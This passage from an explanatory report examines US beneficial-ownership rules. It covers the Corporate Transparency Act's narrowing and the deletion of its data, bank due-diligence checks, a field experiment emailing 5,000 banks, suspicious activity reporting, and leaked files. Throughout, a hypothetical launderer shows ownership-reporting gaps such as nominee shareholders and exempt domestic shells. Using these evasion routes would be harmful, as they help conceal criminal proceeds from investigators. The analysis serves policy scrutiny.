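Each company had to name everyone who held at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control. FinCEN's rule treated senior officers, such as the president or general counsel, as having substantial control, so an American company could hardly claim to have no beneficial owner, as more than 300,000 British companies did. But if Keller's five friends had each held 20 percent of Alder and a sixth had been its president, the sixth would have appeared on the form as a beneficial owner, and Keller would have been missing unless somebody admitted that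 she gave the orders.

The company had to give each owner's full name, birth date and address, and the number of a passport or similar document. New companies also had to name the people who filed their formation papers or directed the filing. Anyone who wilfully lied or failed to report risked a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, a criminal fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

Federal police and intelligence agencies, state and local police, and financial regulators could apply for access to the database. Foreign investigators had to go through a federal agency. A bank could look up a customer if the customer agreed.

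Congress exempted 23 categories of company. FinCEN officials told GAO that these were either companies, such as banks and insurers, whose owners the government could already identify from other sources, or companies that seemed unlikely to launder money. The second group includes firms that have an American office, employ more than 20 people full time and take in over $5 million a year. GAO found that some of the other sources contained little ownership information. A money transmitter that registers with FinCEN has to name only one owner or controller, and Montana does not license money transmitters. A charity's tax return lists its trustees, but in some states a trustee can be another organisation, so the return may not name any individual.

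Congress also allowed the Treasury to exempt other classes of company if it found that their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" to investigators, and if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed in writing.

### Filing and lawsuits

FinCEN published its reporting rule in September 2022 and expected it to apply to about 32.6 million companies. Companies formed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file. Companies formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30. Keller moved her $400,000 through Alder in about a week, and could have finished with the company well before its first report was due.

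Opponents sued almost at once. Fortune (2022) reported in November that a small-business association was challenging the rule, which the Treasury estimated would cost about $85 per business. A federal judge in Alabama ruled the act unconstitutional on 1 March 2024. FinCEN said it would keep enforcing the act against everyone who was not part of that case, according to Hinshaw's *Alabama Federal Judge Finds the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) Unconstitutional*. An appeals court reversed the Alabama ruling in 2025.

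On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the main deadline, a judge in Texas blocked the Corporate Transparency Act nationwide. The Supreme Court let FinCEN resume enforcement while the government appealed, but a second Texas judge had already suspended the reporting rule in another case on 7 January 2025. *Corporate Transparency Act Enforcement Injunction Stayed* (2025), by the American law firm Sidley, reports that after this order was also stayed in February, FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March and said it intended to revise the rule.

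On 2 March, 19 days before the deadline, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against US citizens or domestic companies. On 26 March, FinCEN issued an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public is invited to comment. The rule required reports only from companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States, and even these companies no longer had to name American owners.

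Government figures for how many companies remain covered differ. FinCEN expected about 20,000 to report in the first year, while GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) puts the number still covered at about 124,000. Both figures are below 0.4 percent of the original total. Foreign companies had filed only about 15,000 reports by March 2026.

### Where a company is formed

The exemption depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. In its 2026 risk assessment, the Treasury argued that foreign shell companies are the greater danger because people in sanctioned countries often use them and they can be used to move money beyond the reach of American police. It said the narrower rule dealt with that risk.

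GAO's reply is hard to rebut. A foreigner can generally form an American company the same way a resident can, and that company is exempt from reporting. If Keller lived abroad and registered a foreign company in Wyoming, she would have to report herself as its owner. If she formed a new company in Wyoming instead, nobody would have to report anything to FinCEN. A launderer who knew this would form the new company, so the rule catches foreign owners who don't know about the difference or have some reason to prefer a foreign company.

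GAO cites the case of Luis Reinaldo Ramirez, who led a laundering organisation linked to the Sinaloa drug cartel and used Wyoming shell companies to disguise the origin of cash from drug sales. A court sentenced him in 2024 to ten years in prison for laundering about $16.5 million. The case shows why investigators worry about domestic shell companies. It also gives some support to the Treasury's position, because Ramirez pleaded guilty in December 2023, before the register opened.

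### What the states collect

GAO found that state records are too uneven to fill even part of the gap, although the Treasury has suggested they could. Most states ask for the names of a corporation's directors or officers, but only four jurisdictions collect information about shareholders. Thirty states ask for the names of an LLC's members or managers. The five states with the most companies hold nearly 40 percent of the national total, and two of them, Delaware and New York, do not require an American LLC to name its members or managers.

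| Place | What a company must file about the people behind it |
|---|---|
| Delaware | Corporations name at least one director or officer. LLCs name no member or manager, but the agent who represents the company must check the customer's identity |
| California, Florida, Texas | Corporations name at least one director or officer, and LLCs a member or manager |
| Alaska | Corporations name anyone with at least 5 percent of the shares, every two years |
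| Kansas | LLCs name members with at least 5 percent |
| Arizona | LLCs run by managers name them, and members with at least 20 percent |
| Washington, D.C. | LLCs and corporations name anyone with more than 10 percent or with control, who may be another company |

If Keller's five friends each owned 20 percent of an LLC, they would fall below the federal 25 percent threshold, but the LLC would have to name them in Kansas, Arizona and Washington. Police would then have five people to question. Only Washington also requires the LLC to say who controls it, and Keller could enter another company's name there.

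In December 2023, New York passed a law requiring LLCs to report their beneficial owners to the state from January 2026. But the law borrowed its definition of a reporting company from the federal act and its regulations, so when FinCEN narrowed the federal definition, New York's law narrowed too. The legislature passed an amendment in response in June 2025, and the governor vetoed it. According to Mondaq, the law now covers only LLCs formed outside the United States, and only their foreign owners. Similar bills failed in California and Maryland, and one in Massachusetts was still under study in September 2025. Officials in New York, California and Washington told GAO that they had mainly wanted to identify bad landlords. New York officials also mentioned tax evasion and wage theft.

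### Who used the register

FinCEN planned to give users access to the register in five phases between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Six federal law enforcement agencies joined the pilot. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Secret Service, the Postal Inspection Service and the criminal investigators of the IRS had access by October 2024. The Drug Enforcement Administration gained access in November 2024 and Homeland Security Investigations in March 2025.

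Their searches rose from June to September 2024, dropped sharply in October and mostly stayed low until March 2026, when GAO's data end. FinCEN officials blamed lawsuits, changes to the programme and the interim rule. These probably explain why searches stayed low, but not the October drop. The Texas injunction came two months after that drop, and the interim rule five months after. The Alabama ruling came earlier, in March 2024, but searches rose in the months that followed.

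The agents may have tried a new tool and found little in it, because most companies had until January to file, or the early searches may have been mostly tests. GAO counted searches, not what the agents learned from them, so its figures don't show whether either explanation is right. They do show that use fell while the register was still growing and the government was still defending it.

Three agencies then left. The Postal Inspection Service ended its agreement in June 2025, the IRS investigators ended theirs in July, and the FBI's expired in February 2026 and was not renewed. FinCEN officials said the first two might return, depending on the final rule. Those agencies have little reason to return now that American companies are permanently exempt.

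Nobody else got far in gaining access to the register. In August 2025 FinCEN was handling requests from 22 more federal agencies, half of them inspectors general, who look for fraud and waste in government programmes. By the end of March 2026 it had signed an agreement with one of them, an office of the Treasury itself. FinCEN never reached the phase for state and local police, and no bank gained access.

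### Burden and usefulness

The Treasury's case for ending the reporting requirement rests on cost. Most of the companies that had to report are small and honest, so the work of filing falls mostly on honest owners, and a criminal may simply lie. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the final rule removes a burden from millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". The trade site PPC Land puts the saving at $9 billion a year, or about $280 for each of the 32.6 million companies. That is more than three times the $85 that the Treasury quoted in 2022, although the two figures may not count the same costs.

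If the $9 billion figure is right, the register would have cost about twice as much each year as American authorities took in forfeitures in 2014. To justify that, it would have had to save investigators a great deal of time or prevent a great deal of crime, and nobody has measured either. Evidence from Britain gives the Treasury some further support, since most police forces and agencies there said their register saved time but gave them no new information.

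The Treasury also says it has other ways to learn who owns a company, mainly because banks must ask business customers who owns them. GAO answers that some transactions never pass through a bank with that duty. A bank also learns the owner's name only when the company becomes a customer, which may be long after the company was formed and the original owner has left.

GAO's stronger criticism is that the interim rule contains no analysis supporting the Treasury's finding that collecting ownership information from domestic companies would not be highly useful. The Treasury made that finding in 2025, under a new administration. A year earlier, its own risk assessment had called the lack of timely ownership information the most significant and longstanding gap in the American system.

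The act also requires the Treasury to keep exempt companies under review and to report to Congress if it finds significant abuse. FinCEN told GAO that it would finish the rule before starting that review. In its May 2026 audit, GAO recommended that FinCEN identify ways to deal with the risks from the exemption and give Congress and the police useful information about them. GAO suggested that FinCEN could search suspicious activity reports for high-risk companies rather than restore the old rule. FinCEN rejected the recommendation, repeating that the ownership reports were not useful enough to justify the burden and saying that the Treasury was concentrating on higher risks.

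In comments on the interim rule, prosecutors' and narcotics officers' associations warned FinCEN that criminals would exploit the exemption, while business groups welcomed it. *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections*, by the FACT Coalition, an alliance of transparency groups, accuses the Treasury of siding with fentanyl dealers and tax cheats. Financial firms have a narrower complaint. Randall's (2026) *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* reports that investment advisers face growing gaps in what they can find out about their clients. Banks and advisers never got to use the register, so they have lost the prospect of comparing a client's answers with an official record.

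### The final rule and the deletion

FinCEN issued the final rule on 11 August 2026, and it took effect three days later. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, explain that FinCEN will go through the database once and delete information on domestic companies and on anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, based on documents such as a passport or driver's licence. It will not delete information about US persons in filings made after 10 February 2027.

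In March 2026 the database held about 16.4 million reports, so the 15,000 from foreign companies made up less than 0.1 percent. According to the law firm Procopio, FinCEN wants to remove as much as practicable of the data it would not have collected under the narrower rule. That would include the record of a foreigner who owns a Wyoming shell company, even though the Treasury says it still wants to know about foreign owners.

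Commenters on the rule had asked for the deletion because they feared hacking and misuse. A file of birth dates and identity numbers for millions of business owners would be valuable to thieves. FinCEN checked samples of the pilot agencies' searches every month from May 2025 and had found no misuse by March 2026.

On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon to overturn both rules. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* describes their two main claims, that FinCEN rewrote the act by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover, and that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules. They have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. Sidley's lawyers could not tell whether the deletion had already begun. FinCEN has said it will post a notice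 when it finishes, according to *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* by Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues.

The first claim depends on the Treasury's power to add exemptions. The act sets no limit on how large an exempt class may be, which favours the government. But Congress wrote 23 specific exemptions and attached conditions to any more, which would be strange if it meant to let the Treasury exempt almost everyone. GAO found that the interim rule contained no supporting analysis, which may help the states if the final rule did not make up for it.

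The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) says the exemption hurts state police, though they had not yet received access to the register. Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reports that more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court in June to hear a challenge to the act itself, because they think the power to regulate companies belongs to the states. The Court declined two such cases in October, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The act therefore remains law, and the Oregon court could bring back the duty to report. If FinCEN has deleted the old reports by then, millions of companies would have to file again.

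### What the register's short life can show

The US register shows how easily a government can undo such a control. Lawsuits delayed the register, but an exemption ended it, and the Treasury needed only the agreement of two other departments to grant one. Congress did not vote on the exemption, and the public could comment only after it had taken effect. New York's law then lost most of its force without anyone amending it. Such a register has few defenders when a government decides to drop it, because it burdens honest companies every year and only a few investigators can see its benefits.

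It shows much less about whether a register of this kind works. The 16.4 million reports equal about half the number of companies FinCEN expected to file, and some may be corrections to earlier reports. In Britain only about one company in twenty lacked current ownership information in July 2017, the first point at which all of them should have filed. The comparison is unfair to the American register, because the courts and then the Treasury had removed the deadline for most companies. But with so many companies missing from the American register, an agent who searched it for a suspicious company and found nothing had learned very little.

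Nobody knows how many of the reports were true. Global Witness counted errors in Britain, but only FinCEN and a few agencies could have done the same in the US, and the deletion will remove the data they would need. Filing a false report with FinCEN was a federal crime, which may have deterred some people, but a nominee with a genuine passport could have filled in the form as easily as in Britain.

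## Opening a bank account for a shell company

The register is closed to American companies, so a bank is usually the first US institution that has to ask who really owns a company like Alder.

### What a bank must find out

In the United States, brokers, mutual funds and some commodity firms have the same customer due diligence duties as banks, according to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, which does not list money transmitters among the firms with these duties.

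Alder would first have to show that it exists, usually with its certificate of incorporation and by-laws. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) describes the next step under the 2016 rule. The company must name everyone who owns at least 25 percent of it, directly or indirectly, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as an executive officer. For each person it gives a name, address, birth date and Social Security number, or another permitted number for foreigners. Whoever supplies the information certifies that it is accurate. The bank must then verify each person's identity "to the extent reasonable and practicable", and it can finish within a reasonable time after the account opens.

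As with Britain's identity checks, the bank has to verify who the named people are, but not that they own the company. The American register required companies to report everyone with substantial control, so a truthful report would have included Keller even though her five friends held all the shares. The bank's form requires only one person who runs the company, and Alder's president, the sixth friend, qualifies. If the friends really own their shares and vote as Keller tells them, Alder can truthfully leave her off the form. If they hold the shares on her behalf, she is an indirect owner, and leaving her off makes the form false.

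Next, the bank rates the risk, which should be higher if the company was formed in a country known for corruption or if its owner is anxious to stay hidden. The bank should then make extra checks on high-risk customers, such as asking for evidence of where the money came from. In 2011, Britain's financial regulator found that more than half the banks it surveyed had not made the extra checks (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021, *Behavioral Institutionalism*). Some banks explained that the customers were "very nice" or came from a respectable family.

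### Asking 5,000 banks for an account

After their study of company providers, the three political scientists ran an experiment on banks. *Behavioral Institutionalism* was a conference draft of that work, and the final article, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking bad?*, appeared online in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2024. They did not invent customers this time, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. Instead, they formed real companies owned by one of the three researchers, and research assistants emailed banks under their own names, describing his real consulting work as the business. They withheld only the fact that the emails were part of a study.

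The sample came from the members of SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other instructions for international transfers. It included the headquarters of every member bank and a random selection of branches, about 5,000 offices in all. Each office received three emails, at least three months apart. The emails asked for an account that could send and receive international transfers, and asked what it would cost, how long it would take and which documents were required.

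The researchers varied risk mainly by changing the country where the company was formed, because FATF tells banks to treat a company's home country as one sign of its risk.

| What the company was meant to signal | Where the researchers formed it |
|---|---|
| Low risk, for comparison | Australia, New Zealand |
| A leading financial power | United States (Delaware and California), United Kingdom |
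| Tax haven | British Virgin Islands, Seychelles |
| Corruption | Papua New Guinea, Bangladesh |
| Terrorist financing | Pakistan |

The Pakistani pair was a trust and a company that the authorities had still not finished registering more than two years after the researchers applied. The assistants told the banks that the registration was unfinished.

Half of the emails contained only the basic request. The others added one or more of five messages, such as a reference to the international rules, a mention of penalties, or a statement that the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance. The reward also varied, with the company reporting recent business of more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. All three claims were true because they counted the owner's research grants.

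A reply counted as compliant if the bank asked for the company owner's identification. If a bank asked for "a passport" without saying whose, the assistants wrote back to find out, and banks that still did not ask for the owner's identification counted as non-compliant. Unlike company providers, banks did not have to ask for a certified copy, but the standard for them was stricter about whose document they requested.

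### How the banks responded

According to the 2021 draft, banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent, not counting automatic replies. At that rate, Keller would have to write to four or five banks on average to get one reply, even a refusal.

Most of this silence had nothing to do with risk. Before the experiment, the researchers had sent the banks a harmless question about whether they served international customers, and about 75 percent did not answer. When the researchers then telephoned 95 of the silent banks, more than three-quarters were unreachable on their advertised numbers.

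Among the banks that did respond, the country and the wording made little difference. The abstract published with the data, in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes the banks as moderately responsive to risk and unresponsive to reward, with small effects. The earlier draft called banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk. The later wording is the one to rely on, but in both versions banks barely distinguished between customers whom the rules require them to treat very differently.

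The draft reports that banks were more likely to refuse or ignore a company from Pakistan than one from Australia or New Zealand, and that a demand for secrecy had a similar effect. Both signals also reduced the share of banks that asked for the owner's identification, because banks that might have asked turned the customer down instead. Banks asked companies from the tax havens for the owner's identification less often and did not refuse them significantly more often, which is the opposite of what regulators want.

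A launderer can avoid all of these signals by forming a company in a respectable country and not mentioning secrecy, but an honest business in Pakistan can't easily change its address.

The promised turnover had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. If the emails were split evenly among the three amounts, each group had nearly 5,200, enough to detect a true gap of three percentage points in the reply rate between any two groups about 95 percent of the time. Each group had only about 1,200 replies, so the study could easily have missed an effect of five or six points on the share of replies that were compliant.

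The researchers had described the experiment to 116 scholars of international political economy and asked them to predict the results. The scholars expected many more differences between the groups, and much larger ones, than there were.

### Profit, bias or routine

Findley and colleagues compared their results with three accounts of how banks make decisions. The first is that a bank weighs the fees it could earn against the chance of a fine. On this account, banks should have been more willing to accept a company with $30 million in turnover than one with $500,000, and less willing to accept a risky company than a safe one. The strongest evidence against it is that turnover had no apparent effect. This also counts against the more cynical view that banks knowingly take on criminals for the money, because such banks should prefer rich criminals to poor ones. But banks may have given little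 weight to a figure that anyone could type into an email. The draft also gives turnover as a five-year total, so the largest company's turnover was only about $6 million a year.

The second explanation comes from behavioural economics, which studies how people's judgements depart from careful calculation. People tend to overreact to vivid dangers, for example, so a hint of terrorism might alarm a bank clerk more than a hint of tax evasion. According to Findley and colleagues' summary of the published article, this explanation fits some of the results but sometimes predicts larger effects than they found.

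The third explanation is organisational routine. Large banks write manuals and checklists for opening accounts so that employees don't have to use their own judgement, and many of the replies followed obvious templates. Under the risk-based approach, the same employees are supposed to judge each customer separately. If they follow the routine instead, every customer gets roughly the same answer, which is close to what the researchers observed. The researchers call the evidence for this explanation suggestive, which seems right, because finding little difference between customers is consistent with many theories.

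One finding in the draft fits poorly with the idea that banks respond little to risk because they follow routines. The researchers also wrote to about 7,000 intermediary firms that form companies and help them get bank accounts. These firms are small, sometimes a single person, and have less need for manuals, so the draft reasons that they should have been much more responsive to risk than banks if routine explains the banks' behaviour. They were even less responsive. Perhaps small firms ignore risk because nobody supervises them and banks ignore it out of habit, but that requires a separate cause for each kind of firm.

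Alternatively, the banks may have assessed the risk and given every company about the same rating. A cautious bank might treat any unsolicited request from a foreign consultancy with no local office as high risk, in which case it would hardly matter whether the company was formed in New Zealand or Bangladesh. The experiment can't rule this out because all the companies approached banks in the same way.

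### What an email exchange leaves out

The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the comparisons between countries and amounts are sound for banks' replies to a stranger's first email. Banks do much of their checking later, though. The employee who answers enquiries may send everyone the same list of documents, and a compliance officer may rate the risk only when the documents arrive. A bank that treated Pakistan and Australia alike in its first reply might still have treated them differently once it had the documents.

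For the same reason, an offer by email doesn't show that the bank would have opened the account. It might have insisted on a video call or a visit, searched for the owner's name, or rejected the application without giving a reason. Sharman earlier found that company providers stuck to what they had said by email, but this is little evidence about banks, which are far more heavily regulated. The design also included a later stage in which the researchers would open several accounts and move money between them, which could show whether banks follow through on their offers.

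The email stage probably understates some banks' compliance. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not require the owner's, so the research assistant's passport would apparently have been enough. Some of these banks may have had a proper ownership form that the person who replied did not mention. The emails can also overstate compliance, because a bank that asked for the owner's passport counted as compliant even if it would have accepted a nominee's without question.

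For Keller, the strictness of the checks matters more than whether they vary with risk. A bank that demanded full proof of ownership from every company would score badly on sensitivity to risk but still be very hard to get past. The finding that a third of replies accepted the wrong person's passport is therefore more worrying than the finding that banks treated Bangladesh much like New Zealand.

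### The American rules in 2026

American banks did not have to know who owned the companies they served until the 2016 rule took effect on 11 May 2018. Banks objected from the start to repeating the check each time an existing customer opened another account, because a large company may open several on the same day. FinCEN made exceptions in 2018 for events such as the renewal of a loan or a safe deposit box, and its order of 13 February 2026 dropped the general requirement to repeat the check for each new account. A bank now has to check again only if new facts or its own risk procedures require it. If only its procedures require it, the bank may rely on the information it already has when the customer confirms, even orally, that nothing has changed.

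FinCEN acknowledged that the repeated checks may produce useful information, but it considered them inconsistent with the risk-based approach. Dropping the requirement probably loses little information about a customer who lied the first time and would lie again. It loses more when a company changes hands after opening its account, because the bank used to have to ask who owned the company when it opened another one. The order may also leave a gap for companies that became customers before May 2018. Read literally, it requires a check when a company *first* opens an account, which these companies did before banks had to ask about owners.

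On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this change into the rule. That would make it harder to reverse than an order, which FinCEN can revoke at its discretion. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes two other changes, which carry out an executive order by President Trump. Banks could explicitly ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. They also could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

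Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that the proposal "strengthens our fight against financial crime". The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, also welcomed it. WilmerHale's lawyers approve of ending repeated checks but warn banks to be careful with questions about immigration, because Congress, the states or a later administration may examine their reasons for asking. None of the three changes would help a bank discover that a named owner is a nominee. If Keller's friends are American citizens, they have Social Security numbers and would have no trouble with a question about their right to work.

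Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* describes a separate proposal from April 2026 that would have banks direct more attention to riskier customers and less to safer ones. That makes sense if banks can tell the two groups apart. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do so when a customer first gets in touch, which is when such a rule would first have an effect.

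### Why the bank's check now matters more

Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that FinCEN's final rule on the register left in place the banks' duty to identify a company's owners. In most states, Alder now gives its owners' names only to the bank.

For police, the bank's file is a poor substitute for an ownership register. With a register, a detective who finds Alder's name on a property deed could have searched one database for its owner. Without it, she must first work out which of several thousand banks has Alder as a customer, and if the company has never held an American account, there may be no file. If there is one, it lists the owners as of the day the bank last asked, which since February may be the day Alder opened its first account.

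## Suspicion reports and what leaked files show about flagged clients

Once Alder has its account, the bank learns about the company mostly by watching the money.

### From an alert to a report

The monitoring software at most large banks applies rules to payments. One rule might flag companies that pay out nearly everything they receive within days, so Alder's $400,000 would raise an alert. An analyst clears the alert if it has an innocent explanation. Otherwise an investigator reviews the customer's history and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. American banks must generally file one when a suspicious transaction involves $5,000 or more, according to GAO. They normally have 30 days to file after spotting the suspicious facts, and by then Keller's money would be gone.

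The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, collected 2017 figures from 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicion reports. Some of the banks also recorded when police came back with questions, which they did for a median of 4 percent of reports. At those rates, 1,000 alerts lead to about 40 reports, and police follow up on one or two of them.

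Both steps are approximate. One report can cover several alerts, so analysts may have dismissed fewer than 960 in 1,000. Police can also use a report without contacting the bank. The banks have a reason to stress low figures because they want lighter rules. The data are also nine years old.

The same banks had rated 2.36 million customers as high risk. They reported a median of about 6 percent of these customers, and police made inquiries about 0.3 percent. The study has no matching figures for ordinary customers, so the ratings may still have identified the riskier ones.

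### How much use officials make of the reports

Firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports on cash transactions above $10,000. Judge and Kashyap cite a lower figure of 3.6 million suspicious activity reports for 2022, probably because they counted differently.

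Nobody publishes the share of suspicion reports that an official reads, but sources told BuzzFeed News in 2020 that the majority are never read. The firmer figure that people often quote, about 5.4 percent, is for cash reports. GAO found that law enforcement agencies accessed that share of the cash reports in FinCEN's search system from 2014 to 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). If the $10,000 threshold for filing cash reports had kept up with inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have removed at least 90 percent of cash reports each year since 2014.

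An unread report can still be useful because it sits in a database that investigators search by name, sometimes years later. Officials ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. Many were probably automatic, since all but 2.5 million went through agencies' own systems.

According to FBI figures, about 20,000 reports in fiscal 2025 named a subject of an investigation in five of its programmes, including those for complex financial crime and international terrorism. That is 0.4 percent of the year's total. The reports matter more to investigations than that share suggests, since 39 percent of the FBI's active complex financial crime cases had a link to a suspicion or cash report.

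IRS criminal investigators also publish how many of their cases began with a report, which most figures of this kind leave out. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent of their new investigations started from a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and 89 percent of those started from a suspicion report. Suspicion reports therefore started about one in ten new investigations and at most helped with the rest after they had begun.

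In fiscal 2023 to 2025, IRS seizures averaged $799 million and forfeitures averaged $454 million, or 57 percent of the amount seized. That is far above the roughly 3 percent implied by Judge and Kashyap's older data.

FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and 86 percent said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. It warns that fewer than 80 percent of those invited replied, and that people who find the database useful are probably more likely to answer. GAO has told FinCEN to make its surveys more reliable. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* describes how GAO has also pressed the Justice Department to collect data on how police use the reports, because FinCEN gets little of it.

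### Why banks file so many

A bank bears the cost of writing a report, while the police bear the cost of reading it. Suppose a report costs $500 to write, and missing a launderer costs the bank $1 million in fines and legal fees if a regulator finds out. Both amounts are invented. If p is the chance that this happens with a given customer, the bank saves money by filing whenever

p × $1,000,000 > $500,

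which means whenever p is above 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. For the most doubtful cases that pass this test, police would have to read 2,000 reports to find one that mattered. No regulator fines a bank for wasting their time, and the law protects the bank if the customer sues.

According to The Regulatory Review's summary, Nazzari and Reuter conclude that banks have an incentive to report too much and none to combat laundering. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer describes the resulting reports, many of which covered cash deposits or conduct that was unusual but lawful, and left out the context that police needed.

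Raising the dollar threshold would not reduce suspicion reports much. FinCEN estimated that doubling it to $10,000 would have cut them by 21 percent in 2018, while doubling the threshold for cash reports would have cut those by 65 percent. Police told GAO they still feared losing intelligence.

FinCEN, the US agency that receives suspicion reports, has few staff. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compares FinCEN's $300 million budget with the estimated $59 billion that firms spend on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, or nearly $200 for each dollar FinCEN spends.

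### When the victim raises the alarm

FinCEN does better when someone quickly reports a particular payment as fraudulent. Through its Rapid Response Program, it asks foreign counterparts to stop money that victims have just lost to online fraud. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals worth $362.6 million. Its partners froze $182.2 million of that, about half, and victims got $95.5 million back.

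No estimate of the overall interception rate comes near 50 percent. The 50 percent figure comes from cases in which a victim noticed the loss and the complaint reached FinCEN, so it can't be applied to fraud in general. Still, half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or an executive to get a company to pay the wrong account. Keller's false invoices are close to that, and a customer who phoned the bank on the first day would be a greater threat to her than the monitoring software.

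Detectives who don't know which bank Alder uses can also ask FinCEN for help. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, it can ask nearly 14,000 financial institutions at once whether they hold accounts for a suspect. Police first need credible evidence of laundering or terrorism, and they made only 1,065 requests in fiscal 2025. The requests covered 6,883 people and companies and produced 64,259 matches, about nine for each name.

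### The FinCEN Files

Suspicion reports are secret, so outsiders normally can't see what a bank did after filing one. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation based on about 2,100 leaked reports, known as the FinCEN Files. The reports covered about $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017. Deutsche Bank accounted for about $1.3 trillion of this and JPMorgan for $514 billion.

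The journalists found that some banks kept moving money for clients they had already reported, sometimes more than once. In a case the BBC followed, HSBC reported suspicious payments in October 2013 by WCM777, a business that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money). HSBC filed two more reports in early 2014, but the accounts stayed active until about the time American regulators brought charges in late March. The bank said it had always met its legal reporting duties.

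That may well be true, because American law requires a bank to report a suspicion but doesn't generally require it to refuse the payment or close the account. BuzzFeed News describes this as a loophole that lets banks profit from payments they have flagged while all but protecting them from prosecution. In Britain, by contrast, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent, and it is protected from prosecution if it waits for an answer. If the agency doesn't object within seven working days, the payment can go ahead.

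Some banks had legitimate reasons to keep an account open. Police sometimes ask a bank to do so while they trace the money and identify the people involved, and a sudden closure can alert the customer. Banks have tended to say little to customers for fear of breaking the rule that keeps suspicion reports secret, but in September 2026 American regulators told them they had been free to say more. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains that a bank may ask where money came from, or say that it restricted an account because of suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists.

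We can't infer from the leak how often banks kept clients they had reported. The 2,100 reports were about 0.02 percent of the 12 million or more that firms filed from 2011 to 2017, and they weren't a random sample. Officials had gathered many of them for congressional inquiries into Russian interference in the 2016 election, so the files over-represent large international payments and politically connected clients. The $2 trillion is the total of payments that banks reported as suspicious, not an estimate of laundered money. Some of the payments were surely lawful, and the total may include some transfers twice because two banks reported them.

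What the files do establish is that a report, or even several, need not interrupt the client's business.

### Companies whose owners nobody had on file

The Panama Papers, which ICIJ and its partners published in April 2016, came from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that sold offshore companies. They include the firm's own counts of how many owners it could identify, which are better evidence on that point than any outsider's estimate. In 2015 it knew the real owners of 204 of its 14,086 active companies in the Seychelles, or 1.4 percent. A second leak, in 2018, included counts from the weeks after the firm learned of the first breach. At that point the firm could not identify the owners of more than 70 percent of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or of 75 percent of its 10,500 in Panama.

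These figures are compatible with the email experiments, in which company providers in tax havens asked for identification more often than those anywhere else. Mossack Fonseca sold mostly to banks, lawyers and other intermediaries and left them to check the final customer. A provider could therefore ask for identification when a stranger emailed and still not have the owners' names for thousands of companies sold through intermediaries. Some of the intermediaries will have known who the owners were, but a foreign detective who asked Mossack Fonseca for an owner's name would often have got no answer.

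The Pandora Papers of 2021 drew on about 11.9 million files from 14 providers, so their findings don't depend on one badly run firm. ICIJ found more than 330 politicians and senior officials among the clients. The earlier Panama Papers leak led Mossack Fonseca to close, but it didn't necessarily end its customers' arrangements, since some had moved their companies to another Panamanian law firm.

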